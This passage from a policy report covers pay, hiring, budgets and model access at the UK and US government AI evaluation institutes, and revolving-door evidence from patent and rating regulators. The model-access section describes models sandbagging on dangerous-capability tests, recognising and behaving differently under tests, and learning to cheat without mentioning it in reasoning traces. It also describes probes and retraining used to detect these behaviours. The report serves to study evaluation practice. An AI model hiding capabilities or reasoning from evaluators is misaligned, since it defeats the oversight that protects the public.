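| UK AISI, Level 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | $113,000–$127,000 |
| UK AISI, Level 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | $140,000–$153,000 |
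| UK AISI, Level 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | $167,000–$180,000 |
| UK AISI, Level 7 | £145,000 | $193,000 |
| CAISI evaluator | $121,785–$197,200 | $121,785–$197,200 |
| NIST AI standards architect | $85,447–$187,093 | $85,447–$187,093 |

The American salary range for evaluators comes from NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026), and the biology specialist's post had the same range. Both ends were 1% higher than in NIST's December 2025 notice, *Apply on USAJobs*. The maximum looks like a general federal ceiling, because NUWC Division Newport's *Engineer or Scientist* (2026) listed the same maximum for a Navy engineering manager in Rhode Island.

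Britain pays its evaluators more than ordinary civil-service rates by adding a technical allowance to their base salary. The AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, a notice that closed in June 2026, listed a base of £71,525 and an allowance of £73,475 at Level 7, the top level. In the institute's newer notice, *Expression of Interest*, the base was £3,080 higher and the allowance £3,080 lower, leaving the allowance at nearly half of the total. Level 7 staff therefore still earned £145,000 and gained only about £890 a year in pension contributions, which the government pays at 28.97% of the base.

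Few recruits start near the maximum. The post that closed in June was for researchers who study whether models hide their reasoning or recognise when they are being tested, and UK AISI expected to fill it at Level 4. A specialist in one of the hardest problems in evaluation would therefore earn about as much in London as the lowest-paid CAISI evaluator. Yet UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff, while CAISI had a few dozen people in all. The comparison is a little unfair to CAISI because it has an office in San Francisco, where living costs are high and the leading labs are close by, so the same salary is a bigger sacrifice there than in London.

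The labs pay much more than either government. Many of UK AISI's staff gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies, according to The New York Times. The value of such a package usually includes shares that the employee earns over several years, so it is higher than a year's pay. For example, a lab might offer a researcher $500,000 a year in salary and $2m in shares spread over four years. That package totals $4m, or $1m a year, which is about five times the federal maximum, and only half of it is cash. A government could choose to match the cash, but it has no shares to offer.

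Shares can also make it expensive to join the government. Ian Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic, sold his stake to avoid a conflict of interest after he joined what became UK AISI. The New York Times reported in 2026 that Anthropic was worth about $4bn at the start of 2023 and could soon be worth $900bn. If later share issues had halved an investor's portion of the company, $100,000 of shares from early 2023 would be worth about $11m at the $900bn valuation. No plausible government salary could make up for a loss like that. Hogarth called his choice "expensive" but right.

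### Rules that shrink the pool

CAISI employs only US citizens, which rules out the many foreign researchers at American labs. UK AISI can hire applicants of any nationality, but they need a criminal record check and basic security clearance, and the institute strongly prefers people who could also pass a counter-terrorism check. Some jobs require more vetting. Xander Davies, an American who meets CAISI's citizenship rule, leads UK AISI's red team in London. He joined the institute after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco.

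The American center also expects its employees to work in person from Washington or San Francisco. UK AISI asks for three days a week in person, and some staff can work from government offices in cities such as Edinburgh or Bristol.

Successful applicants for the February vacancy at CAISI had to pass a drug test and declare their financial interests within 30 days of starting and every year after that. NIST also warned that it might require a one-year trial period, after which they would lose their jobs unless the government certified in writing that keeping them was in the public interest. This risk is serious for someone who would have to leave a lab, and perhaps give up unvested shares, to take the job, but smaller for a new graduate.

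Some of the requirements had little to do with evaluating AI. Every applicant had to show IT-related customer service experience, for example, and NIST would read only the first two pages of a résumé. But NIST ignored degrees and judged applicants by their experience, so a good researcher without a doctorate could qualify.

Security clearance can add months to hiring even when an agency has the money and wants to move quickly. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend American networks against hackers, lost about 1,000 people, nearly a third of its workforce, in the first months of President Trump's second term. In June 2026 the homeland security secretary said that CISA probably needed around 600 more people and that hiring them could take a year. About 250 prospective recruits (more people than UK AISI employs) were waiting for clearance in September,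 according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*.

### Ways round the rules

Governments already have several ways to loosen these rules, though each deals with only part of the problem. NIST advertised the February vacancy under direct-hire authority, which it may use for occupations with a severe shortage of candidates, so it did not have to score and rank the applicants or give preference to military veterans. Direct hiring can shorten selection, but it does not raise the pay ceiling, make foreigners eligible or speed up a clearance.

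NIST could extend the appointment for up to four years without advertising the job again. An appointment of that length suits someone who wants to return to research, and it gives the center more time to benefit from what the person has learned than a two-year tour of duty would.

Secondments let people work for the government while remaining employed elsewhere, and UK AISI takes some of its staff this way. The main American scheme for borrowing staff excludes companies. The BRIDGE AI Act, a Republican bill in the House, would create a pilot programme to bring in specialists from companies as well as universities and national laboratories, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. The programme would be at CISA rather than CAISI.

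Special pay scales would let governments pay evaluators above the ceiling. H.R. 9363, the bill to write CAISI into law, would let CAISI pay up to 15 technical experts at high executive rates, according to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises legislation. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, proposed removing the limit of 15 but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right number, Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported.

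The limit saves little money. If the center paid each of the 15 experts $100,000 more than the normal maximum, it would spend an extra $1.5m a year, or 7.5% of the $20m that the bill would authorise. For 50 experts, the extra cost would be $5m.

### The budget fight in Congress

For fiscal 2026, Congress told NIST to spend "no less than" $55m on AI research and measurement, but only "up to" $10m on CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ. NIST could have given the center less without breaking its instructions. The center had also received $10m in each of the two previous years, FedScoop reported, although the models it tests had become far more capable.

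H.R. 9363 would authorise $20m a year from 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called that "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100m, which he also withdrew. House spending rules blocked the increase, but the committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, said he supported more than $20m, and the senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have voted for the amendment.

Obernolte also conceded that nobody could yet say exactly how much money the center needed. His $100m figure is an informed guess by the center's main supporter in Congress, and he did not present a staffing plan with it.

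Even if a bill passed, it would not fund the center. An authorisation sets out what Congress may spend, and Congress then has to provide the money in a separate spending law. The White House has sent mixed signals about funding. Kratsios said in July that CAISI could use more resources, but the administration's budget for fiscal 2027 asked for only $854m for NIST as a whole. NIST currently has $1.85bn, of which $662m is earmarks, money that members of Congress direct to particular projects. Excluding earmarks, the request was a 28% cut. A House subcommittee preferred a cut of about 14% on the same basis, according to the figures in Rock-Torcivia (2026), *House panel reins in Trump’s proposed cuts to science funding*. The center's share is not clear from either figure, but under either proposal more money for CAISI would have to come out of a smaller NIST budget.

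By the start of December 2026, none of the larger sums had become law. The last action listed in the American Institute of Physics's legislative record, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), is the science committee's vote for H.R. 9363 on 25 June. According to the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti, Obernolte still hoped in November that, before the new Congress meets on 3 January, the House would pass the summer's broader AI bill, which includes $100m a year for the center from 2027 to 2029. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the House draft would also let the center pay critical technical experts above the usual government limits.

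He may lose control of that effort. The draft Great American AI Act grew into the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that his Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without him. Democrats will control both chambers in January. Bills that have not passed by then will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

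In the meantime, the government is funded by a stopgap law that expires on 11 December, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026). Such laws generally keep agencies' funding near the previous year's level, so the center probably still has about $10m a year, plus its temporary loan.

### What the money would buy

For a rough calculation, suppose that every evaluator earns the top public rate, $197,200 in the United States or £145,000 in Britain, and that benefits, pension and office space cost another $80,000 (£60,000) per person. Suppose also that half of the budget pays for evaluators and the rest for compute, security, managers and support staff.

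| Annual budget | Evaluators it would pay for |
|---|---|
| $10m (CAISI in fiscal 2026) | About 18 |
| $20m (H.R. 9363) | About 36 |
| £66m (UK AISI) | About 160 |
| $100m (Obernolte's figure) | About 180 |

The assumptions fit the American center reasonably well, since it had slightly more than 20 staff in late 2025. They overestimate the number of technical staff at UK AISI, which has over 100, even though most of its offers are below the maximum. The institute must be spending a larger share of its budget on other things than the assumptions allow. A hundred evaluators at the top rate would cost it £20.5m, less than a third of its budget. If its pay scale allowed, it could pay each of them another £100,000 for about £10m more.

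The next table gives the cost of 100 evaluators at different rates, with the same $80,000 added for each. The rates above the federal maximum are assumptions, not reported averages.

| Pay per evaluator | Cost of 100 evaluators a year |
|---|---|
| $197,200, the federal maximum | $28m |
| $500,000, a lab's salary without shares | $58m |
| $2m, with shares worth $1.5m a year | $208m |
| $5m, for the most sought-after researchers | $508m |

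The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy expected competitive pay to be prohibitively expensive for a permanent force of several hundred specialists. Whether it is too expensive for 100 evaluators depends on whether "competitive" pay includes shares. A center with $100m could match the assumed lab salary, excluding shares, for all 100 and have $42m left. UK AISI could do the same with its existing funding, but would have only about $30m left for everything else. CAISI could not come close, because half of its $10m budget would pay for only eight people at $500,000 each, or two at $2m.

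Matching the shares as well would cost $208m, about twice what Obernolte asked for. That far exceeds either institute's budget, but a government could afford it. The sum is less than a third of the $662m in earmarks in NIST's current budget. Even at $5m each, 100 evaluators would cost less than those earmarks.

The obstacles to paying $500,000 are therefore mostly legal and political. A federal evaluator on that salary would earn more than the president ($400,000) and several times as much as NIST scientists in the same building. British ministers would have to defend a similar gap while telling nurses there was no money for a raise. These objections may be strong enough to rule out such salaries, but they concern fairness and politics, so a bigger budget would not resolve them.

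A more practical objection to matching lab pay in full is that a lab could keep raising its offer to retain one of its best researchers, since a single hire may be worth tens of millions of dollars to it. The government would be more likely to succeed with people whom the labs want but do not consider irreplaceable.

### Why people come, and how long they stay

The people who turned down the labs are good evidence that some excellent researchers will work for much less money, but weaker evidence of how many will. The New York Times interviewed people who had chosen UK AISI, and nobody has counted those who rejected it over salary and joined OpenAI. Davies was 25 when the newspaper interviewed him. A 40-year-old with children and a large holding of lab shares might care just as much about AI safety and still turn down the job.

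UK AISI can also offer work that no single lab can. Its researchers use unreleased models from several developers, though this access depends on the labs' goodwill, and they can compare how competing companies' models reason. They can also publish their work, collaborate with outside scientists and pursue ideas without having to turn them into products.

The American center attracted strong people too, despite its small budget. Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, became its head of AI safety, and Transformer described its technical talent as some of the strongest in Washington. It has since become a less attractive place to work. The administration stopped it from publishing its assessments, removed a new director after four days, and in October planned to move three senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).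 The Associated Press reported that the center had lost staff, but not how many or why. A researcher who took a pay cut to inform the public would have less reason to stay once the center stopped publishing.

Representative James Walkinshaw warned that it would be hard for CISA to win people back after officials had publicly criticised the agency and pushed staff out. But the government's US Tech Force has hired nearly 500 engineers from private companies to secure government systems. Engineers evidently will join the federal government in large numbers when it runs a serious recruitment drive, although far more people can secure systems than can evaluate frontier models.

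There is little public information about how long evaluators stay. Hogarth still chairs UK AISI after three years, but a committed founder's tenure is weak evidence of how long a typical engineer stays. The effect of short stays is easier to estimate. Suppose an institute has 100 technical posts and takes six months to fill each vacancy. If people stay for two years, about 20 posts are empty at any time and the institute has to hire 40 people a year. If they stay for four years, about 11 are empty and it has to hire 22.

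Halving the time to hire would fill as many posts as doubling the length of stay. With two-year stays and three-month vacancies, about 11 posts would again be empty. So faster clearances could give an evaluator nine more working staff without raising pay. The evaluator would still lose experience faster than with four-year stays, because half of its staff would always be in their first year.

This suggests different explanations for the two countries. In Britain, the allowance and the mission have been enough to recruit about 100 specialists. UK AISI probably loses some of the more experienced people over money, especially those with valuable shares. It could test this cheaply by raising the pay of its ten most senior researchers by £200,000 each, which would cost £2m a year, about 3% of its budget.

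In the United States, low individual pay explains less of the problem. CAISI's $10m budget would keep it small even if every applicant accepted federal pay, and the citizenship rule excludes many potential applicants. NIST declared a severe shortage of candidates in February, but the declaration covered whole occupations and was a condition for using direct-hire authority, not a count of people who wanted to work at CAISI. According to NIST, all six of CAISI's teams had stopped hiring by 30 September. A higher pay ceiling might persuade some staff to stay, but it cannot bring in anyone new until CAISI has jobs to offer.

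## Model access and compute

Skilled evaluators can test an open-weight model without the developer's consent, and they can buy access to a closed model once the developer puts it on sale, but customers get the version with safeguards. Evaluators who probe models as customers also risk losing their accounts or facing legal threats, according to earlier research cited in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026). Some of the strongest models never go on general sale, so evaluators can test them only if the developer agrees.

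### What different kinds of access reveal

An evaluator with black-box access can send a model prompts and read its answers. Grey-box access adds some of what happens between the prompt and the answer, such as the reasoning trace, the steps a model writes out before it answers. White-box access covers the whole model, including its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds.

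| Access | A question it can answer | A question it cannot answer |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Can the model break into this simulated network? | If the model fails, is it incapable or holding back? |
| Grey-box, with reasoning traces | Does the model's written reasoning mention that this looks like a test? | If the reasoning mentions nothing, did the model fail to recognise the test? |
| White-box | How much retraining would it take to remove the model's safeguards? | Will the model behave safely in situations that nobody has tried? |

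A model might score 20% on a test of dangerous chemistry because it lacks the knowledge or because it is underperforming on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. An evaluator with black-box access can only try more prompts. An evaluator with the weights can briefly retrain the model on a few dozen correct answers and then test it on different questions. If its score rises to 80%, the model almost certainly had the knowledge already, since a few dozen answers could not have taught it so much. If the score stays at 20%, the evaluator has better evidence that the model lacks the knowledge, though another method might still have drawn it out. Some developers sell limited retraining as a service, so the evaluator may not always need the weights.

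Access to the weights also helps evaluators test models that recognise tests. An evaluator can record a model's internal activity during obvious tests and ordinary requests, then train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell them apart. If the probe detects test-like activity during a safety test, the evaluator can suppress that activity and see whether the model behaves worse. This method does not rely on the model's own account of its reasoning, which may omit what influenced the answer. However, the probe may have learned to detect something superficial, such as the formal wording of most tests.

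Adan and colleagues argue that an evaluator with full control over a test's design but only black-box access still cannot rigorously examine many safety properties. They draw on the more general argument in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). Evaluation practice does not yet reflect this argument. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum, requires only that evaluators can send a model open-ended queries, and treats access to its internals as the ideal. An evaluation could therefore meet the standard without establishing whether the model was sandbagging.

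Black-box access is enough for some important findings. UK AISI found without the weights that GPT-6.2 Astra could get through a whole simulated network, although it needed OpenAI to switch off the safeguards. Developers also have a good reason not to share the weights, because every copy is another target for thieves. An evaluator could avoid holding a copy by running white-box tests on the developer's machines, as an embedded evaluator might, but the developer would then control the equipment as well as the model.

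### What UK AISI receives

The labs give the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) more access than their customers get. In a mid-2026 job advertisement, AISI offered access to unreleased models and to reasoning traces from several labs' models, which the new hire might use to compare how easily people can monitor different models. Staff also review the labs' risk assessments and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough, before the labs decide whether to deploy.

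The same advertisement mentions probes and other white-box methods for finding misalignment that a model's behaviour doesn't show. It does not claim that labs supply the weights of closed models, and the experiments it describes in most detail use open-weight models. The institute can learn a lot from these, for example by reproducing a kind of misalignment that appears when training rewards a model for cheating. But a probe that works on an open-weight model may not work on a stronger closed one, and the institute would need access to the closed model's internals to find out.

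It is less clear how much the AI Security Institute knows about training. The New York Times reported that the institute's researchers do not receive information about how the top models are trained, while the institute claims it has "privileged access" to AI companies' "development approaches". Both could be true if the companies describe their safety work in general terms but keep their data and training methods secret.

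Those methods affect how an evaluator should read a reasoning trace. If a developer penalised a model during training whenever its trace mentioned cheating, the model may have learned to cheat without mentioning it. An evaluator would find fewer worrying traces and could not tell whether the model had stopped cheating or had only stopped writing about it. One sentence from the developer disclosing the penalty would change how she interprets every trace, but she cannot discover the penalty from the traces themselves.

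Outsiders cannot easily check even which models the institute receives. In January 2026 a parliamentarian noted that Google DeepMind had provided Gemini 3 before release, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Kanishka Narayan replied that the government did not give "a running commentary" on the models being tested, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). There may be good commercial reasons for this, but as a result the public usually learns of a gap in access only when a company or journalist reveals it.

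### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and restricted it to approved partners. Eight days later, ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had not submitted the model to UK AISI, although it had given access to similar American organisations. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing.

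Both Anthropic and UK AISI have confirmed that the institute did not get access to Mythos 5.1. Anthropic announced that the model was available only to a set of US organisations. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told a House of Commons committee that Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access", according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*. He noted that his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

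Anthropic's reason for excluding the British is less certain. According to the Greek news site Enikos, Anthropic's announcement said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad as soon as possible. This suggests that the government had some say in who received the model, but not that it told Anthropic to exclude the British. The government had already intervened in June, when it temporarily barred foreign users from Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

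On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from UK AISI until US authorities had tested them. It cited a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. The official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure first, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model", as quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

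A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. OpenAI declined to comment, and neither the White House nor Anthropic publicly confirmed the request. The evidence for the request is strong because officials of both governments described it, though all of them were anonymous. There is much less evidence that the companies withheld the three models launched on 22 September, or that the same request explains what happened with Mythos 5.1.

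The official's claim of a long-standing policy is compatible with UK AISI's earlier tests if American evaluators went first. The policy would then give UK AISI less time to test before release. If a lab made a model available four weeks before release and the US review took three, UK AISI would have one week. In April, UK AISI took six days to publish findings on the first Mythos model, so a week is enough for a useful first look, but not for a long search for hidden faults or for the developer to fix many of them.

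The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Narayan, by then the AI minister, announced that Britain had worked with the US government to keep its pre-release access to the most powerful models. When a journalist asked how durable the arrangement was, he replied that "when you're reliant on someone else's technology", you have to be clear-eyed about how permanent any outcome is, but that he was very confident Britain could test the latest generation of models, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

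The Zero Energy results of 1 December support him on OpenAI, because they came from a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. It is unclear whether UK AISI has ever received Mythos 5.1. Either way, a White House request with no published legal basis put the institute's access in doubt for more than two weeks.

### A legal right of access

The European Commission can require developers to give it access to their models. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce Article 92 of the EU AI Act, which lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model if the developer's documents are not enough to assess compliance, or if the Office is investigating a systemic risk. The Commission may also ask for source code, so its powers could extend beyond black-box testing. A developer with a turnover of €50bn could be fined up to €1.5bn for refusing.

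It is unclear whether the Commission has yet used Article 92 to gain access to a closed model, but its position was weak before August. When Anthropic restricted the first Mythos model in April, Politico contacted eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe. Only Germany's said it was in talks with the company, and it had not been able to test the model. The AI Office was in regular contact with Anthropic under the EU's code of practice for AI models but did not answer when asked whether it had access to Mythos, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. UK AISI had no legal right to the model but had already published its results by then. Its staff and its relationship with Anthropic were more useful for gaining access than a law the Commission could not yet enforce.

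EU law still has gaps. It applies to models that developers place on the EU market, and Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so the Commission might have had no right to access it. A binding US export ban would be a bigger problem, because a company could not obey it and also give the Commission the model. EU law is therefore most useful for models already on the EU market, whereas UK AISI does much of its most valuable work before release.

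British MPs also want a statutory power to access models. In November the Commons committee responsible for business and science listed the lack of one among ten critical weaknesses in Britain's safeguards, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The committee proposed a regulator, separate from UK AISI, that could require independent checks of developers' safety claims, pause high-risk training and block deployment. UK AISI would supply technical evidence, and ministers would decide how much risk society should accept.

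The main argument against compelling access is that it could make developers share less. OpenAI gave UK AISI a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without its usual safeguards, and several labs share reasoning traces. A company under a legal order might hand over only what the order specified, and only after legal review. Separating the regulator from the institute would help only partly, because the labs would know that anything they told the institute could reach the regulator.

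A legal right could still work as a fallback. The institute would ask for models as it does now, and the regulator would step in only if a developer refused. A British legal duty would have given the companies a reason to turn down the White House's September request, though it would not have forced Anthropic to defy a binding American order.

### Who controls the test

UK AISI could have designed any test for Mythos 5.1, but it had no access to the model. Adan and colleagues distinguish these two kinds of control in the PAAI framework (power, access, adequacy and independence). They divide power into design authority, which is control over what to test and how to score it, and infrastructure authority, which is control over the compute, data, money and models that the test needs.

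The rest of the framework covers the consequences of that division. Access covers the terms for using the infrastructure, such as how long an evaluator may use a model and whether it can renew the arrangement. Adequacy covers whether the evaluation is rigorous enough and fits the place where people will use the system. An evaluator is independent if it can choose its targets, publish its findings and keep testing new models without anyone else's approval.

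The two kinds of power combine in four ways:

| | The evaluator controls the infrastructure | Someone else controls the infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator designs the test | Constrained independence: the main limit is resources | Dependent innovation: the evaluator cannot run or sustain its own test unaided |
| Others design the test | Execution without design: the evaluator runs other people's tests | Extractive collaboration: the evaluator supplies data or labour |

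Adan and colleagues first applied the framework to 12 African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. Only two were highly independent, and both controlled their own infrastructure as well as their test designs. The teams that controlled only their test designs had at most partial independence. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run a test as part of independence.

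They then looked at richer countries to see whether African evaluators simply lacked resources. Ten members of an international network of AI safety institutes had carried out three joint tests between November 2024 and July 2025. In each, the lead institutes also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. In the second, for example, Singapore ran all the tests in ten languages on its own platform and wrote the guide that other institutes used to label the answers.

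Money does not fully explain which participants ran the models. Australia ran independent tests in the second and third exercises, and France, South Korea and the EU AI Office ran tests in the third. The published reports record no model runs by Kenya or Canada. Canada is a rich country, and its work was to translate and label test data and write the analyses for Cantonese and Farsi. The reports do not show whether either country wanted to run models or preferred to specialise, and they may omit some of the smaller participants' work.

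Kenya's role grew between the second and third exercises. In the second, it labelled and analysed answers in Kiswahili. In the third, on AI agents, it also wrote new tasks about fraud and phishing, but an institute leading the exercise ran them and scored them with its own tools. The automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The Kenyan staff were probably best placed to notice mistakes in Kiswahili, but they did not control the scoring. The study does not show that this division of labour caused the mistakes.

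The framework also fits the British case, although Adan and colleagues have not yet applied it to national evaluators' work with the labs. UK AISI controls the design and the infrastructure when it tests open-weight models on public computers. When it tests closed models, it controls the design, while the developer controls the model and usually the machines it runs on. Britain is therefore one of the network's strongest members when institutes work together, but it can still suddenly lose the ability to test a particular model.

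### What compute can buy

UK AISI has priority access to British supercomputers, but it cannot run GPT-6.2 Astra on them unless OpenAI hands over the weights. It can use them to retrain open-weight models, train probes on those models and repeat experiments many times. To test a closed model, the institute usually has to send prompts to the developer's machines and either pay for the tokens or accept free use, which makes it more dependent on the developer.

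The successful Zero Energy run used only about $50 worth of tokens, so 1,000 runs like it would cost about $50,000. Other evaluations need far more tokens, because an agent can keep working on a hard problem for a long time. UK AISI capped its standard cyber tasks at 2.5 million tokens each when it measured progress in spring 2026, but has used up to 100 million in experiments, according to *Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026).

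The next table shows what that difference could cost at an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, for an evaluation of 100 tasks with ten attempts at each. Prices vary a lot between models, and an attempt that finishes early costs less.

| Tokens per attempt | Cost per attempt | One model, 1,000 attempts | Five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | $12.50 | $12,500 | $62,500 |
| 100 million | $500 | $500,000 | $2.5m |

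At the higher limit, testing five models would take nearly 3% of UK AISI's annual budget of £66m and about a sixth of the American center's $15m for this year. That $15m also has to cover salaries, security and everything else. Either could afford one such evaluation, but the American center would struggle to repeat it every time a lab released a new model.

The cheaper evaluation is useful for comparing models, but it can make them look less dangerous than they are, because a hostile state trying to break into a power company would spend more than $12.50. UK AISI warned in July that developers and policymakers risk underestimating models if they rely on low-budget tests, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). Recent models gain the most from a larger token budget,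 so an evaluator with little money is likely to get its least accurate results for the models that matter most.

Evaluators also need enough compute to test a model repeatedly. In May, a newer version of Mythos completed Cooling Tower, a simulated network that no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts. If its true success rate was 30%, an evaluator limited to three attempts would have had about a one-in-three chance of seeing none succeed, and might have reported that the model could not complete the network.

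In October the British government promised UK AISI an extra £120m, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If that covers three years, it would raise the institute's annual funding by £40m, or about 60%. A tenth of the increase would pay for two more five-model evaluations a year at the higher limit.

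## What other regulators show about the revolving door

More money would let UK AISI hire more people from the labs, and some of them would eventually want to go back. Government evaluators have existed for only three years, so there is little direct evidence of how wanting to go back affects their findings. Economists have studied the same problem for much longer among patent examiners, government lawyers, bank supervisors and credit-rating analysts. Some found favouritism, while others found that officials who leave for industry are unusually strict. These results conflict less than they seem to, because an official can be strict with most firms and lenient with the one she wants to join.

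### Two predictions

An official who wants a job in industry can do favours for the firms that might hire her, or she can impress them by doing her present job well. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) calls the first the rent-seeking hypothesis and the second the human-capital hypothesis. The second goes back to a 1995 model by the economist Yeon-Koo Che. If firms hire former officials for their skill, officials work harder to acquire it, and a regulator may gain from letting them leave.

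The two ideas predict different things:

| Comparison | If officials court employers | If strict work raises their market value |
|---|---|---|
| Officials who later leave and those who stay | Leavers are more lenient | Leavers are at least as strict |
| One official's decisions on her future employer and on other firms | She is more lenient to the future employer | She treats them alike |
| Years when industry is hiring and years when it is not | Officials are more lenient when it is hiring | Officials work harder when it is hiring |

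Counting moves can't show which idea is right, because both predict that many officials will leave for industry. Chicago Booth reported that former staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, filed 789 notices in five years saying they intended to represent outside clients before the agency. That count doesn't show whether they had been the SEC's most lenient staff or its toughest.

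To tell the two apart, a researcher has to know who made each decision and where that person went next. The researcher also needs some idea of what the decision should have been, since an official may have rarely punished a firm because the firm was honest. The best studies get this from random assignment of cases, a second opinion on the same case, or later events.

### Patent examiners and their future employers

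American patent examiners decide whether an invention deserves a patent and how much it should cover. Most join the patent office straight from university. After two years they typically earn about $75,000 to $104,000, and many leave for law firms that file patent applications, where a newly qualified patent lawyer can earn $160,000. Examiners therefore decide applications from firms they may want to join.

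*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) links over a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them, and those examiners to the firms that later hired them. The applications date from November 2001 to the end of 2015, and the patent office granted 63% of them.

In an invented example of their comparison, Ana and Ben both examine applications from law firms X and Y. Ana later joins X, and Ben stays at the patent office. The table shows the share of each firm's applications that each examiner grants.

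| Examiner | Firm X | Firm Y | Gap between the firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, who later joins X | 82% | 66% | 16 points |
| Ben, who stays | 70% | 62% | 8 points |

Ana grants X's applications 12 percentage points more often than Ben does. That overstates her favouritism towards X, because she also grants Y's applications 4 points more often than he does. She grants X's applications 16 points more often than Y's, but X may file better applications, since Ben also grants X's more often, by 8 points. Subtracting Ben's 8-point gap from Ana's 16-point gap leaves 8 points that neither her general generosity nor the usual quality of X's applications can explain.

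Tabakovic and Wollmann made this comparison across all the examiners and firms. With their strictest controls, examiners' grant rates were 8.5 percentage points higher for the firms that later hired them. With fewer controls, the gap was as large as 11.9 points.

There is still an innocent explanation. Ana might by chance have received unusually good applications from X, granted them on their merits, and then applied to work at the firm because it had impressed her. The patent office makes this less likely by assigning applications more or less at random within specialised teams, though an examiner can still learn which firms she likes.

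Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21–27% fewer citations than comparable patents. Citations are a rough measure of quality, but the gap is what we would expect if examiners had approved weaker applications. If X had sent Ana better inventions, other inventors should have cited them more.

Tabakovic and Wollmann also looked at firms that examiners might have joined but did not. An examiner who wants to move to Chicago does not know which Chicago firm will have a vacancy, so she has a reason to please several. Examiners' grant rates were 5 percentage points higher for other firms in the same postal district as their eventual employer. They also favoured firms near the universities where they had studied, but colleagues who stayed in government did not. An examiner chose her university before she saw any applications, so the firms' work could not have influenced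 that choice.

Examiners also favoured future employers more when jobs were plentiful. Their extra generosity averaged 7.4 points in years of weak private-sector job growth and 16 points in years of strong growth. An examiner's honest opinion of a firm seems unlikely to follow the business cycle.

Together, these tests are strong evidence that some examiners were courting employers. The study, revised in 2024, is still a working paper and has not been formally peer reviewed. It does not claim that anyone made a deal, since an examiner may simply avoid annoying people she is about to ask for a job.

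The same study gives some support to the human-capital hypothesis. Patents granted by examiners who later left received about 6–9% more citations overall than those granted by their colleagues. The leavers may have been better examiners except when they dealt with firms they might join. Tabakovic and Wollmann are reluctant to infer much from this, since the two groups may differ in other ways.

### Accurate analysts who made exceptions

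Credit-rating analysts, who judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, behave in a similar way. Investment banks that sell the debts often hire them. In *The Job Rating Game* (2019), Kempf studied 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's and 24,406 of their ratings of securities backed by pools of loans, issued between 2000 and 2009.

Kempf could check the ratings against later corrections by a separate team at Moody's and against investors' losses. Analysts who were one standard deviation more accurate than average, a large but not extraordinary lead, were 78% more likely to get a job at a prestigious bank that sold such securities.

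That could simply be because banks hire clever people, so Kempf looked at how the same analysts' work changed when their chances of a bank job rose, for example because banks were hiring more. A one-standard-deviation rise in those chances improved their accuracy by 38–44%. Analysts apparently worked harder because they hoped to move to a bank.

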